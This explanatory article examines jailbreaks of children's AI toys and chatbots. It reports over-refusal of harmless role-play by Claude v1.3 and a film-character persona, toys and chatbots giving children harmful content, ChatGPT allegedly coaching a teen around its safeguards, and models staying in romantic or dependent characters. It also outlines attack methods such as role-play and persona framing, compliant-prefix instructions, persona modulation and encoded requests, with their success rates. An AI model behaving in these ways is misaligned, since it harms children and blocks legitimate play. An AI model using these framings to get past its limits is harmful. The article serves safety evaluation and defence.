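# Adversarial prompts against children's chatbots: role-play, gradual escalation and the classification of jailbreaks

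## How the limits of a children's chatbot are set and enforced

A child-facing chatbot is a conversational AI product that a company markets to children, or that someone has set up for an account known to belong to a child. Some are apps, and others are built into stuffed animals, dolls and small robots that connect to the internet, pick up a child's speech through a microphone and answer aloud. Most run on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The company selling the toy usually pays for access to a model built by someone else and adds guardrails, which are measures meant to keep replies within set limits, such as training, written instructions or a filter.

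Mattel's Hello Barbie, a talking doll from 2015, recorded what a child said while holding down the doll's belt buckle. It sent the recording to a server, where software chose the best match from thousands of lines that writers had composed and approved in advance. In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the yearly toy-safety survey of the American consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) contrast the doll with newer toys that use language models. A language model composes a new reply each time, so nobody at the toy company has seen the sentence before the child hears it.

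### What a language model does with a conversation

A language model continues text. Its developers run it over huge amounts of text from books and the internet and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts the next word, or piece of a word, well. To produce a reply, the model calculates a probability for each possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the reply is complete. The choice usually involves some chance, which probably explains why Murray and colleagues got different answers when they asked the same toy the same question twice.

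The model itself retains nothing from one turn to the next. When a child asks a fourth question, the product's software combines the maker's instructions, the three earlier questions and their replies, and the new question into one text, and the model processes all of it afresh. The model appears to remember the conversation because the software supplies the transcript each time. A toy can bring up the name of a child's dog a week later because software stored the name and added it to the text.

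The maker's instructions reach the model as text, in the same stream as everything the child has said and the model has answered. Developers train models to give these instructions priority, but this is a learned tendency that later text can counteract. Instructions of 300 words make up most of the text at the first question but only about a twentieth of it after 6,000 words of play. Their share of the text does not by itself determine how much influence they have, but long conversations do seem to cause trouble. In PIRG's 2026 tests, the filters of two toys became less reliable as the conversations went on, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

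### One question, layer by layer

An adult who asks how to light a candle should get an answer. If a six-year-old asks a plush bear the same question, the bear's maker presumably wants a different response, perhaps that candles are a job for grown-ups.

Toys differ in when their microphones record. Murray and colleagues tested one toy that records while the child holds down a button and another that starts at a wake word and keeps recording for ten seconds after speech stops. A third listens all the time, which they discovered when it joined a nearby conversation. An always-on toy can therefore treat speech from siblings or a television as part of the game.

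Speech recognition software then turns the sound into text. Common Sense Media, an American children's media group, tested the toys Grem, Bondu and Miko 3 for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). It found that such toys switch on at the wrong moment, miss things said to them and struggle with some speech patterns. Every later layer works from the transcript, so mistakes at this stage carry forward. If the software transcribes "candle" as "camel", a filter for questions about fire will miss the question.

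Some products have an input filter that checks the transcript before the model processes it. The filter may be a list of forbidden words or a separate program trained to recognise risky subjects, and it can replace the model's answer with a stock one. Word lists are crude and can over-block, which means refusing harmless or educational requests. For example, a list that blocks "match" also blocks a question about a football match.

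Next the software adds the system prompt, the standing instructions that the product maker gives the model before the user speaks. The bear's system prompt would set its name and manner, state the age of its listener and list the subjects it should refer to a parent. A toy maker can write a system prompt in an afternoon and change it overnight, so it is the easiest way to turn a general model into a children's character.

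The model that receives all this has had safety training. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks and defences, divides this work into two stages. Before the main training, developers remove harmful or biased material from the data. Afterwards, they train the model further on curated examples of good answers, and then on human preferences between competing replies. The resulting model strongly tends to refuse certain requests, but does not always do so, and its developer has fitted this behaviour to the general public. It may still explain clearly how to light a candle. On the many subjects that are suitable for adults but not for a six-year-old, the bear depends almost entirely on what its maker has added.

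Common Sense Media attributes the inappropriate replies it recorded to gaps between the model, which is trained on adult material, and the child-safety layers added later. This explanation is plausible, but the group's testers could observe only what the toys said, so they could not tell which layer had failed.

An output filter may check the finished reply before the toy speaks it. Model developers sell or supply some of the safety tools. OpenAI told Murray and colleagues that it gives companies tools for detecting harmful content, but PIRG could not establish whether toy makers were required to use them or whether they did. Google builds safety features into its Gemini models, but under the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), each product's developer decides which settings the product needs. An inappropriate reply that gets through every layer to the child is called a leak-through.

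Common Sense Media lists content filters, time limits, conversation histories and usage monitoring among the common parental settings. Apart from content filters, these settings limit how long a child talks or let a parent find out afterwards what was said. Grem and Bondu provide written transcripts, but Miko 3 does not.

| Layer | What it does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Turns the child's voice into text | Toy maker |
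| Input filter | Checks the text before the model processes it | Toy maker, sometimes with the model developer's tools |
| System prompt | Sets the character, the audience and the subjects to avoid | Toy maker |
| Safety training | Makes the model inclined to refuse some requests | Model developer |
| Output filter | Checks the reply before the toy speaks it | Toy maker, sometimes with the model developer's tools |
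| Parental settings | Limit time and topics, show past conversations | Parent, within what the toy maker offers |

These distinctions are less clear in real products. FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but Murray and colleagues found that owners could choose a different model through a web page, which also changed the trained refusals. Parents would struggle to find out whose model Curio's toys use. The fine print only listed companies that might receive the child's data, including OpenAI and Perplexity.

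A teenager's account on a general chatbot is a simpler case because one company controls every layer except the parent's. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* describes a system that predicts a user's age and gives the model separate instructions for teenagers. Shops can also refuse to sell a toy. Giella (2026) reports in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* that Amazon now requires brands of AI toys to get approval before selling there.

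### Why a toy for three-year-olds can run on a model closed to them

Companies advertise these products for very young children. *AI-Powered "Safe Roleplay" Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, a plush cat, was advertised as offering "safe roleplay" from the age of three. Yet users of OpenAI's services must be at least 13, according to the company's page on a Brazilian law, *The Brazilian Digital Statute for Children and Adolescents*. In a March 2026 letter, senators cited OpenAI's own advice that ChatGPT is not for children under 13 and asked why the company would then partner with Mattel (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

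Model developers have two kinds of customer, who accept different terms. A person who opens ChatGPT accepts the consumer terms, which set a minimum age. A toy maker accepts the terms for developers and buys access through an application programming interface (API), which lets its software send text to the model and receive replies. The child playing with the toy has no account with the model developer, so none of the developer's age checks apply to the child.

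OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* allows products that serve minors. Developers must obey child-protection and privacy law and take "reasonable steps" to keep content safe and suitable for the age group. These steps "may include" age-appropriate filters, monitoring with a route for escalating dangerous conversations, and age checks where the product calls for them. The guidance is stricter about data, saying that developers should not process the personal data of children under 13 without first arranging zero data retention, a setting under which OpenAI does not store the data that passes through its API. OpenAI reserves the right to audit and can suspend developers for serious or repeated breaches.

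That seems to conflict with what OpenAI told Murray and colleagues in 2025, that users under 13 may not use any of its models. The two positions are compatible only if the "user" is the toy company and the child is the toy company's customer, not OpenAI's. This is a coherent legal position, but it leaves the toy maker to design nearly every child-specific limit.

Google's Gemini API terms, in force since March 23, 2026, bar developers from using the service in any product directed at people under 18 or likely to attract them. This appears to rule out every AI toy, but the terms do not cover direct use of Google's cloud platform, which has its own contract. Landymore's *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports that PIRG found at least five toys whose sellers claimed to use Gemini. Those claims did not by themselves prove a breach, because the sellers might have had access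 through the cloud platform or might not have been telling the truth.

Landymore also gives the minimum ages for other developers' chatbots, 13 at Meta and xAI and 18 at Anthropic, and describes how PIRG tested the enforcement of such rules by applying for developer access at five companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number; only Anthropic asked what the product was for and whether minors would use it. PIRG then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms, each in under 15 minutes. OpenAI replied that its rules apply to every developer, that it acts against violators and that it runs automatic classifiers on the traffic. It had cut off FoloToy in November 2025, but FoloToy went on advertising a newer OpenAI model. PIRG could not determine whether the advertisement was false, FoloToy had opened a new account, or it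 was using one of the models that OpenAI lets anyone download.

Age labels leave another gap, since Common Sense Media found toys labelled 13+ whose advertising featured children between three and eight. A 13+ label may satisfy a contract, but it doesn't adapt the toy's replies to younger children.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and ordinary errors

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to produce output its guardrails are meant to prevent. Peng and colleagues define jailbreaking more narrowly, as an adversarial attack designed to bypass safety mechanisms. Their definition fits deliberate attempts, whether by a security researcher or a fourteen-year-old trying to make a toy swear, but it fits less well when a small child gets the same result by accident.

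In prompt injection, the unwanted instructions come from outside material. For example, a child might ask a homework app that summarises web pages for help with volcanoes, and the page it fetches might contain hidden text telling the model to do something else. The child has done nothing unusual. The attack can work because the software puts the page in the same stream of text as the maker's instructions and the child's question, so the model may treat the hidden text as another instruction. A talking toy bear that fetches nothing from the web is much less exposed, though an always-on microphone could, in principle, pick up instructions from a nearby television.

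Usage of the terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" is not settled. Peng and colleagues name them side by side at the start of their survey, then list prompt injection as one of the strategies for jailbreaking. The distinction is worth keeping for a children's product because the remedies differ. A maker can guard against injection by restricting what the product fetches, but this does nothing about what a child says to the product.

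Children's chatbots make ordinary errors that involve no attacker and break no safety limit. Tangermann reports that some toys that NBC News tested switched from English to Mandarin without warning or had trouble spelling "apple". Common Sense Media's testers got confident but wrong answers about science and history. No guardrail existed to stop these faults.

The hard cases are plain questions that get terrible answers. The Pixie-Paw cat described historical atrocities to NBC's testers in graphic detail. If a simple question about history was enough to prompt that, nobody had bypassed a limit, because it was either missing or very weak. One way to check is to make the same request plainly in a fresh conversation, several times because replies vary by chance. If the forbidden reply appears just as often, the earlier story or build-up made no difference. The maker then has to write or strengthen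 a limit, rather than make an existing one hold under pressure.

### Attack success rate

Researchers usually report the strength of a jailbreak as an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of target requests, that a judge decides produced a forbidden reply. The two methods can give very different rates. If testers write 20 requests that a toy should refuse and try each one five times, they make 100 attempts. If the judge marks 12 replies as forbidden, and these came from 8 different requests, the rate is 12% by attempt. It is 40% by request (8 out of 20), because a request counts if any of its five tries succeeds.

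Both figures describe the same toy on the same afternoon. With more tries, the number of requests that have succeeded at least once can rise but not fall, while the success rate per attempt should stabilize. A figure is therefore hard to interpret without the number of tries, and a child who talks to a toy every day makes many tries.

The rates also depend on the judge. If a stricter judge disqualified three of the 12 replies, and each was the only success for its request, the rates would fall to 9% and 25%. The judge is often another language model, and Peng and colleagues warn of systematic biases in this practice and basic limits in the measure itself. A mildly unsuitable reply and a graphic one can each count as a single success. Refusals of harmless questions are not counted, so a bear that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero.

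## When a child's message counts as adversarial

Security researchers usually start from a threat model, which describes who might attack a system, what they want and what they can do. In most jailbreak research, the attacker is an adult with a forbidden aim or a program that writes and revises messages. A six-year-old who asks a plush bear how to light a candle is neither, but other people might say the same words to the bear.

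| Speaker | Why they might ask | What they might do after a refusal | Who could be harmed by the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious child | Has just seen a birthday cake | Ask why, or change the subject | The child |
| Child testing limits | Knows the bear should not say, and wants to see it slip | Try again another way | The child |
| Adult tester posing as a child | Needs to record the reply | Try the next wording on the list | Nobody directly |
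| Adult seeking to harm children | Wants to know how far the bear's limits reach | Keep trying, or pick another product | A child who uses the bear later |

The bear's software transcribes all four voices as the same line of text. A known account may indicate the speaker's age but not their purpose. This matters less for a toy than for a general chatbot, because the toy's reply, that candles are a job for grown-ups, works for everyone in the table. The same reply from a general chatbot would be useless to the many adults who have a candle to light.

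An adult who wants to harm children gains little from a toy bear's answers and would more likely ask a general chatbot for help in approaching a child. *LLM Safety for Children* (Rath, Shrawgi and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study by Prosser and Edwards that tested several language models' protections against grooming and found all of them severely vulnerable. The child at risk in such cases is not in the conversation, so limits on what a toy may tell a six-year-old would not help.

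### The curious child and the adversarial adult

Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, contrast a "Curious Child" with an "Adversarial Adult". Most jailbreak studies, they write, presume a hostile adult or an automated attacker, whereas children use different tactics:

- repetition, or asking again after a refusal;
- literalization, which the paper does not define but which presumably means taking the chatbot's words at face value;
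- appeals to empathy, such as pleading or saying they are scared;
- topic smuggling, which means putting a forbidden subject inside a story or a homework question.

The paper offers no data from real children to show that these tactics distinguish children from adults. Some of them resemble how children respond to being told "no", but adults also use stories to bring up restricted topics.

The study's prompts have a related weakness. A language model wrote the first versions, and an automated process then revised each one up to 15 times, favouring wordings that avoided a refusal. Adult testers entered the results through a child's account. The prompts were therefore written in a child's voice but refined with the persistence of an attacker. Ersoz and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check the prompts against real children's speech or with specialists in child development. They say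 the prompts may have missed features of that speech, including repetition and emotional appeals, two tactics they consider typical of children.

Rath and colleagues also used simulated children. They wrote 560 child personas with different personalities and interests, and had a lightly guarded model play each one in a conversation of up to five turns, steering it towards a harmful subject. They did the same with adult personas. The six models tested, which are now old, gave harmful replies more often to the child personas in all 14 categories. For sexual content, they gave harmful replies in 75.4% of conversations with child personas and 16.7% of those with adult personas. Part of the gap may come from how the replies were judged, since a reply about gambling or alcohol can be acceptable for an adult but unsuitable for a child.

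In about a quarter of the conversations with harmful replies, the chatbot gave the first one in response to the opening message, before any escalation. But each opening message came from a persona designed around a type of harm, so these results are weak evidence of how often a merely curious child would receive a harmful reply.

### What pupils asked a school chatbot

Records of what real pupils typed are rarer. *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025), a paper from Singapore's Government Technology Agency that presents test questions for child safety, analyses two collections of anonymous chat logs. One held 282 prompts from a single science class, and the other held 26,525 from a general teaching chatbot that several teachers used. The paper describes the users as middle-school students, but the two teachers interviewed for it worked in primary schools, so the pupils' ages are uncertain.

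Many of the questions were about sex. Some were ordinary questions for children growing up, about what sex is or how to kiss, and others were more explicit. One pupil asked for a sexual story about someone who was presumably a classmate, another asked for a poem on a pornographic subject, and the chatbot wrote both. Other pupils swore at it, tried racist slurs on it or asked about crimes, including violence against classmates and stealing from a teacher.

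Pupils who asked about crimes typically wanted to know how to commit them legally. Khoo and colleagues infer that the pupils knew the acts were illegal and wanted a way around the law. That may be right, but a ten-year-old who asks for a legal way to rob a teacher could just as easily be joking. The logs contain no student IDs, so nobody can check what else the same pupil asked that day or tell whether the unsuitable prompts came from dozens of children or a few persistent ones. The paper also gives no count for each subject, so it shows that such questions occur in classrooms but not how common they are.

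The teachers were better placed to see children's motives. One said that pupils asked inappropriate questions far more often when working alone, because in groups classmates would alert the teacher. The other had noticed that pranksters soon got bored, which suggests that a dull refusal may be enough to stop many of them, though a security researcher would not expect it to stop an attacker. Two teachers are a small sample, but their accounts are based on observing children, unlike the simulations.

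Khoo and colleagues found the question "My mum says I'm a mistake, am I?" alongside questions about sex and crime. It does not seem to be an attack, but a careless answer could harm the child more than a swear word would.

Kurian, whose research is described in the University of Cambridge's *AI Chatbots have shown they have an 'empathy gap'* (2024), argues that many children treat chatbots as nearly human and trust them accordingly. The "empathy gap" means that a chatbot produces sympathetic language without any real grasp of a child's feelings. A child may confide in it and get a reply that is useless or dangerous. Kurian's best-known example involves an older kind of voice assistant, Amazon's Alexa. A ten-year-old girl, who was not trying to get around any restrictions, asked it for a challenge to pass the time, and it suggested a potentially fatal stunt with electricity that it had found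 online.

If Kurian is right, a child who uses some of the tactics that Ersoz and colleagues list may not be manipulating anyone. A child who pleads with a chatbot bear may believe that it can be persuaded, as a friend can, whereas an adult might use the same words as emotional pressure to get past a guardrail.

One of the Singapore teachers gave a seemingly opposite explanation, that pupils felt very safe because they were "just communicating with a chatbot". Both explanations could be true if children find a chatbot human enough to talk to but not to tell them off. Rath and colleagues cite research suggesting that children may tell AI assistants about difficult events more openly than they tell parents or therapists. Kurian's argument draws on selected cases and earlier studies, not a new experiment, so it explains how the trouble can arise better than how often it does.

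### Boundary walking and guardrail erosion

Boundary walking means moving towards a forbidden reply in small steps over several turns, on purpose or not. The phrase has no settled published definition. Ersoz and colleagues use "boundary testing" for a similar idea, but that term suggests the child knows where the boundary is. A child who starts by talking about birthday cakes may, without planning to, end up asking how to light the candles.

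Guardrail erosion means that guardrails become less reliable as a conversation lengthens, with or without an attacker. Suppose the bear deflects the candle question at breakfast but answers it after an hour of talk about dinosaurs. The child asked the same question both times and did not lead up to it, so only the amount of text before it changed. PIRG's testers seem to have seen something like this in the two toys whose filters weakened over time, though it is unclear from the reports whether their questions also became bolder.

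A tester can separate erosion caused by a long conversation from the effect of gradual escalation by asking the same question in three settings: in a fresh conversation, after a long unrelated chat, and after an equally long approach to the subject. More failures after the unrelated chat than in the fresh conversation would point to erosion. If the gradual approach produces even more failures, the steps themselves are having an effect. In ordinary play the two will often occur together, since a child who drifts towards a subject also makes the conversation longer.

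Published figures often mix the effects of a conversation's length and its direction. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's death, cites OpenAI's own test results for GPT-4o, the model he used. On requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o had a perfect safety score when testers sent one message at a time, but scored 73.5% in conversations of several turns. That is a large drop on a subject where failures can be fatal, but the results don't separate the effect of length from that of direction. The two tests may also have contained requests of different difficulty.

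### Defining an attack by intent or by effect

Peng and colleagues define jailbreaking as an attack designed to bypass safety mechanisms, so whether a message counts depends on what the speaker is trying to do. Intent matters mainly because it predicts what will happen after a fix. Suppose a toy maker's new filter catches 95 of every 100 ways of asking a forbidden question. Few curious children will happen on the other five, so for them the problem is mostly solved, but someone determined to get the answer will keep trying until they find one.

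It is hard to define adversarial messages by intent because intent does not appear in the transcript. A real homework question and one that uses homework as a pretext can be identical, word for word. Children's motives also change as they talk, and a child who began with a sincere question may carry on because the toy said something funny. Worse, such a definition leaves out accidents, which a toy's guardrails exist mainly to prevent.

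The broader definition of a jailbreak identifies an attack by its effect. This avoids the guesswork, because a tester only needs to look at the reply. But it can make a child's plain question look like an attack, and it lets a company that never wrote a limit blame a jailbreak for the result. The fresh-conversation check described earlier removes some of this confusion. The definition also excludes failed attacks, such as when an adult spends an evening trying to get a forbidden reply from a toy and fails.

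For a children's chatbot, it makes most sense to count failures by their effect and to consider intent only when deciding whether to suspend an account or report someone. An unsuitable reply that gets past the safeguards is just as unsuitable for a child who was joking as for one who was curious. Decisions about the user, however, depend on whether that user is a mischievous ten-year-old or a predatory adult.

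Product liability law offers a third test. According to the *Raine* complaint, a design is defective in California if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or "reasonably foreseeable" way, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. The first standard covers misuse that the company could have foreseen.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. That August, his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and they later filed a *First Amended Complaint*. Adam was using the general version of ChatGPT, not one made for children. The two sides disagree about whether he "circumvented" its safeguards.

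OpenAI responded to the lawsuit in November 2025 by arguing that Adam had repeatedly bypassed ChatGPT's safety mechanisms (Storyboard18, *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide*, 2025). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations* quotes the filing's list of possible causes, which includes "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". The company also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times over about nine months (Silberling, *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*, 2025). All Global News reported that OpenAI also relied on its terms of service, which forbid users to bypass protective measures.

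The family's original complaint holds the product responsible, alleging that ChatGPT told Adam what kind of explanation would keep the conversation going and so taught him how to get around its limits. It also cites OpenAI's written rules for the model, which told it to refuse requests about self-harm but also, the complaint says, to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users to clarify what they meant. According to the complaint, OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, but no safety feature ended the conversations or notified his parents.

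The two accounts agree on more than the word "circumvented" suggests, since the complaint also describes ChatGPT offering crisis resources and then continuing to engage. OpenAI's figure of 100 referrals therefore supports both sides, because it shows that a safeguard activated many times without stopping what followed. If the allegations are accurate, the replies count as a failure under a definition based on effect. Under a definition based on intent, much depends on who came up with the pretext, because a teenager who takes up one the chatbot offered differs from one who arrives planning to deceive it.

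Going by the complaint, "circumvention" seems a poor description, particularly if the company's own monitoring had already detected the danger. But a complaint presents one side's selection of the evidence. OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the excerpts need more context, which it gave the court along with transcripts under seal. A December 2025 update to the statement says that the family had chosen to keep only some of the transcripts sealed.

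The phrase "unforeseeable use" may matter more than "circumvented". The family says the opposite, that Adam used the product in a reasonably foreseeable manner. The studies that Ersoz and colleagues review show that researchers had been publishing ways to talk chatbots past their limits since at least 2023. This makes it hard to argue that OpenAI could not have anticipated such conversations in general, though a court would still have to consider Adam's in particular.

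No trial has settled the matter. On February 3, 2026, in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy joined the Raine case with 11 others for shared management and paused them all until a new judge took over. OpenAI had supported the move and Matthew Raine had opposed it. The order did not address whether Adam had circumvented anything. By August the cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman, who approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

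*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 lawsuits by December 1, 2026. A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. If it is a service, product liability law and its stricter standards would not apply, and the families would have to rely on other claims, such as negligence.

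## Why role-play and fiction weaken a model's limits

Suppose the toy bear is playing a pirate captain. A six-year-old tells the captain that the ship's lamp has gone out in a storm and asks how to relight it. The "lamp" is a candle on the kitchen table. Presenting a request as part of a character, story or game is called role-play framing.

### Persona, story and user role

Persona framing asks the model to answer as a particular character. In jailbreaks written by adults, that character often recognises no rules. A toy's persona usually comes from its system prompt, so the toy is already playing a character, such as a captain, when the child first uses it.

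Story framing places the request inside fictional events, such as a storm at sea. The model can narrate what a ship's crew does next without playing a character. If the story explains how a sailor lights a lamp, a child can use the same instructions to light a real candle.

In user-role framing, the user claims a role that makes the request seem legitimate, such as a pupil with homework or an author who needs a realistic detail. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a harmful request disguised as an educational question. A ten-year-old user who claims to be a pupil is usually telling the truth.

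These framings often occur together, and their effects don't simply add up. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, split role-play jailbreaks into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions on how to answer, then tested every combination. A part that had little effect alone could have a much larger effect when combined with the others. A toy maker who tests only the captain persona or only the storm scenario may miss a failure that occurs only when they are combined.

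The same defence can also work better against fiction than against personas. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), researchers strengthened the internal signal that leads a model to refuse. Fiction attacks then succeeded 16.5% of the time, but persona attacks still succeeded at least 30% of the time. The persona rate fell to 17.5% only when the researchers also suppressed the model's internal representation of the character. These results may not apply to most toys. The paper's explanation is for models with unusual designs, whereas most chatbots are transformers, and the relationship between persona and refusal was reversed in the two transformers tested.

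### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed the two standard explanations of why jailbreaks work. One is competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims are usually compatible, but a prompt can make them conflict, so that the chatbot can refuse only by disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or producing very unlikely text.

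They tested the idea by telling GPT-4 to begin its answers with a phrase of cheerful agreement. The phrase is harmless in itself, but text that opens this way rarely turns into a refusal. GPT-4 then gave forbidden answers to seven of 32 harmful requests (22%), compared with two when it was told to begin with a neutral greeting. A second method, which ruled out the usual wording of a refusal, worked on eight requests (25%), and on none when its rules were reversed. The samples are small, but both results fit the explanation.

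The pirate captain has the same problem. Its system prompt contains instructions to stay in character and to send questions about fire to a grown-up. If it answers the child's question about the lamp in pirate talk, it stays in character but fails to send the child to a grown-up. The conversation so far also consists of pirate questions and answers, which makes a sober warning about candles unlikely to come next.

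Mismatched generalisation means that a model's abilities extend to requests its safety training did not cover. Wei and colleagues' clearest example is a request written in a computer encoding. GPT-4 had learned to read the encoding during training on a huge body of text, but it had probably never seen examples of refusing encoded requests. The attack rarely worked on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo because that model mostly failed to understand the requests.

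In the captain example, mismatched generalisation would mean that the model had trained on plain questions about children and matches, but on few about relighting a ship's lamp in a storm. It has still processed enough sea stories to describe how to relight one, so it might answer without treating the question as one about a child and fire.

Each explanation has a different fix. If the objectives compete, the maker can have the chatbot refuse within the game, for example by playing a captain who lets only the grown-up crew touch a flame. That won't help much if the model fails to connect the lamp with a real candle. The model then needs training examples worded as pretend play, or a filter that checks stories for real dangers.

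A tester could get some idea of which applies by giving the child's sentence to the same model without the persona and asking whether a child could get hurt. If the model identifies the danger there but still gives instructions when playing the captain, the problem is probably competing objectives. The test is rough because a direct question about danger prompts the model to look for one, and because both problems can be present at once.

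Wei and colleagues attribute popular role-play jailbreaks mainly to competing objectives, because these prompts contain detailed instructions for playing the character. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also attributes jailbreaks that claim an educational or research purpose to competing objectives. Neither explanation was proven in 2023, when Wei and colleagues could study GPT-4 and Claude only from the outside. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy* still described the reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood.

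### What changes inside the model

Researchers can look inside models whose developers publish the weights. Chowdhury and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. They recorded the model's internal state for both and took the difference between the two averages, which gave a pattern associated with harm. They measured this pattern twice, first where the model processes the request and again just before it starts its answer. A score near one meant the pattern was about as strong under role-play as in a plain request, and a score near zero meant it had nearly vanished.

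When role-play turned a refusal into an answer, the pattern stayed strong at the request but weakened where the answer began. Refusals returned when the researchers edited the model's internal state to undo part of this change, which shows that the change helped cause the failure.

In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), researchers found a similar result without using a role-play prompt. They pushed a Llama model's internal state towards a compliant persona, and its refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. Removing the persona's contribution at a late stage of processing brought the rate back to 96.8%, while removing a random component changed nothing. Apparently, the model was still producing the signal to refuse, but the persona was suppressing its effect.

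The results of both studies support competing objectives over mismatched generalisation as an explanation, at least for the obviously harmful requests that such tests use. The danger in a child's question about a ship's lamp is much less obvious, and a model could fail to recognise it. Mismatched generalisation may therefore matter more in children's play than in these experiments.

Personas can also make a model more cautious. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), a safety monitor persona raised the refusal rate on one set of jailbreaks from 53.2% to 70.9%. However, *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) cites earlier research in which negative personas greatly increased toxic replies but positive ones gave only limited protection. A toy maker's choice of character therefore affects safety, but a kind character won't make up for weak limits.

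### Measurements from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, Wei and colleagues tested a popular role-play jailbreak from a prompt-sharing website. It succeeded on 97% of the 32 harmful requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% with GPT-4, but on none with Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Anthropic seems to have trained Claude specifically to refuse harmful role-play. But under the same framing, Claude also refused a harmless request included as a check.

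Later that year, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, used a language model to write persona prompts automatically. Persona modulation steers the target model towards a personality that is likely to comply with a particular kind of harmful request. It raised GPT-4's rate of harmful answers from 0.23% to 42.5%. With the same prompts, the rate was 61.0% for Claude 2, the successor to the Claude model that had resisted every role-play attack a few months earlier. The two studies used different requests and judges, but the contrast suggests that learning to refuse familiar characters did not protect Claude against new ones.

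All of these models are now obsolete. The best recent comparison is *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. It tested eight models that anyone can download, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. Each attack was a single message. Attacks using role-play and templates had the highest average rate of unsafe replies, 35.7%, while encoding tricks, direct attempts to override the rules and small changes of wording had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%. The same models gave unsafe replies to 11.08% of the requests when the testers asked plainly.

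The ranking is more informative than the percentages. In a check against human judgments, the automated judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe replies. At that error rate, it would have flagged more than the reported 35.7% of role-play replies even if all of them had been safe. The error rate must therefore have been lower in the full test, but by an unknown amount, so the true share of unsafe role-play replies is also unknown. Errors may also have varied between types of attack. The low rate for encoding tricks is hard to interpret too, because some models may not have understood the messages.

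Model size seemed to matter. Averaged over all types of attack, the three smaller models gave unsafe replies about 21 percentage points more often under attack than when asked plainly. Three of the five larger ones gave them less often under attack, possibly because they recognised the attacks or failed to follow them. Smaller models are cheaper to run, which could tempt a toy maker to use them. Three small models are too few to establish that size matters, however, and Maple and colleagues left out closed models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

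Playing an ordinary fictional character can weaken a model's limits even without a jailbreak. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) assigned eight characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000, to seven models. At the start of a conversation, the models followed more harmful requests when playing a character than when not, but they also refused more harmless ones. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing a film character, refused to give Minnie Mouse's address, whereas without the persona it explained that Minnie lives in a cartoon world. Over more than 100 rounds, the models stayed in character less and refused more of the harmful requests.

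Newer models also fail by staying in character when they should step out of it. In *CAREBench* (2026), a set of child-safety tests, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning failed 33.1% of all prompts. On prompts about relationships with an AI, Grok took on romantic or dependent characters without redirecting the user. Kimi, a Chinese model, also answered in character when a user was upset about losing an AI companion, then helped design a way to preserve the relationship.

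### When pretend play is the product

A children's toy can't treat elaborate role-play as a warning sign, as a general chatbot can, because young children pretend constantly and the maker has usually chosen the toy's character to encourage it. The captain, the storm and the child who really is a pupil supply all three framings even when no one is attempting an attack.

Claude v1.3 refused harmless requests because they came inside a role-play, and a simple ban on role-play would have the same effect. Such refusals are an annoyance on a general chatbot, but they would keep the pirate toy from playing a captain looking for treasure and the plush cat from offering the "safe roleplay" it was advertised for.

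Companion apps, which let users talk to an artificial friend, partner or fictional character, depend on role-play even more. On Character.AI, one of the largest, users had created more than 10 million characters, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of its young users. The site offered word games and ready-made fantasy scenes, and its characters included Dora the Explorer and others from preschool programmes. One feature let children talk to characters that sang and moved, even if they could not yet type.

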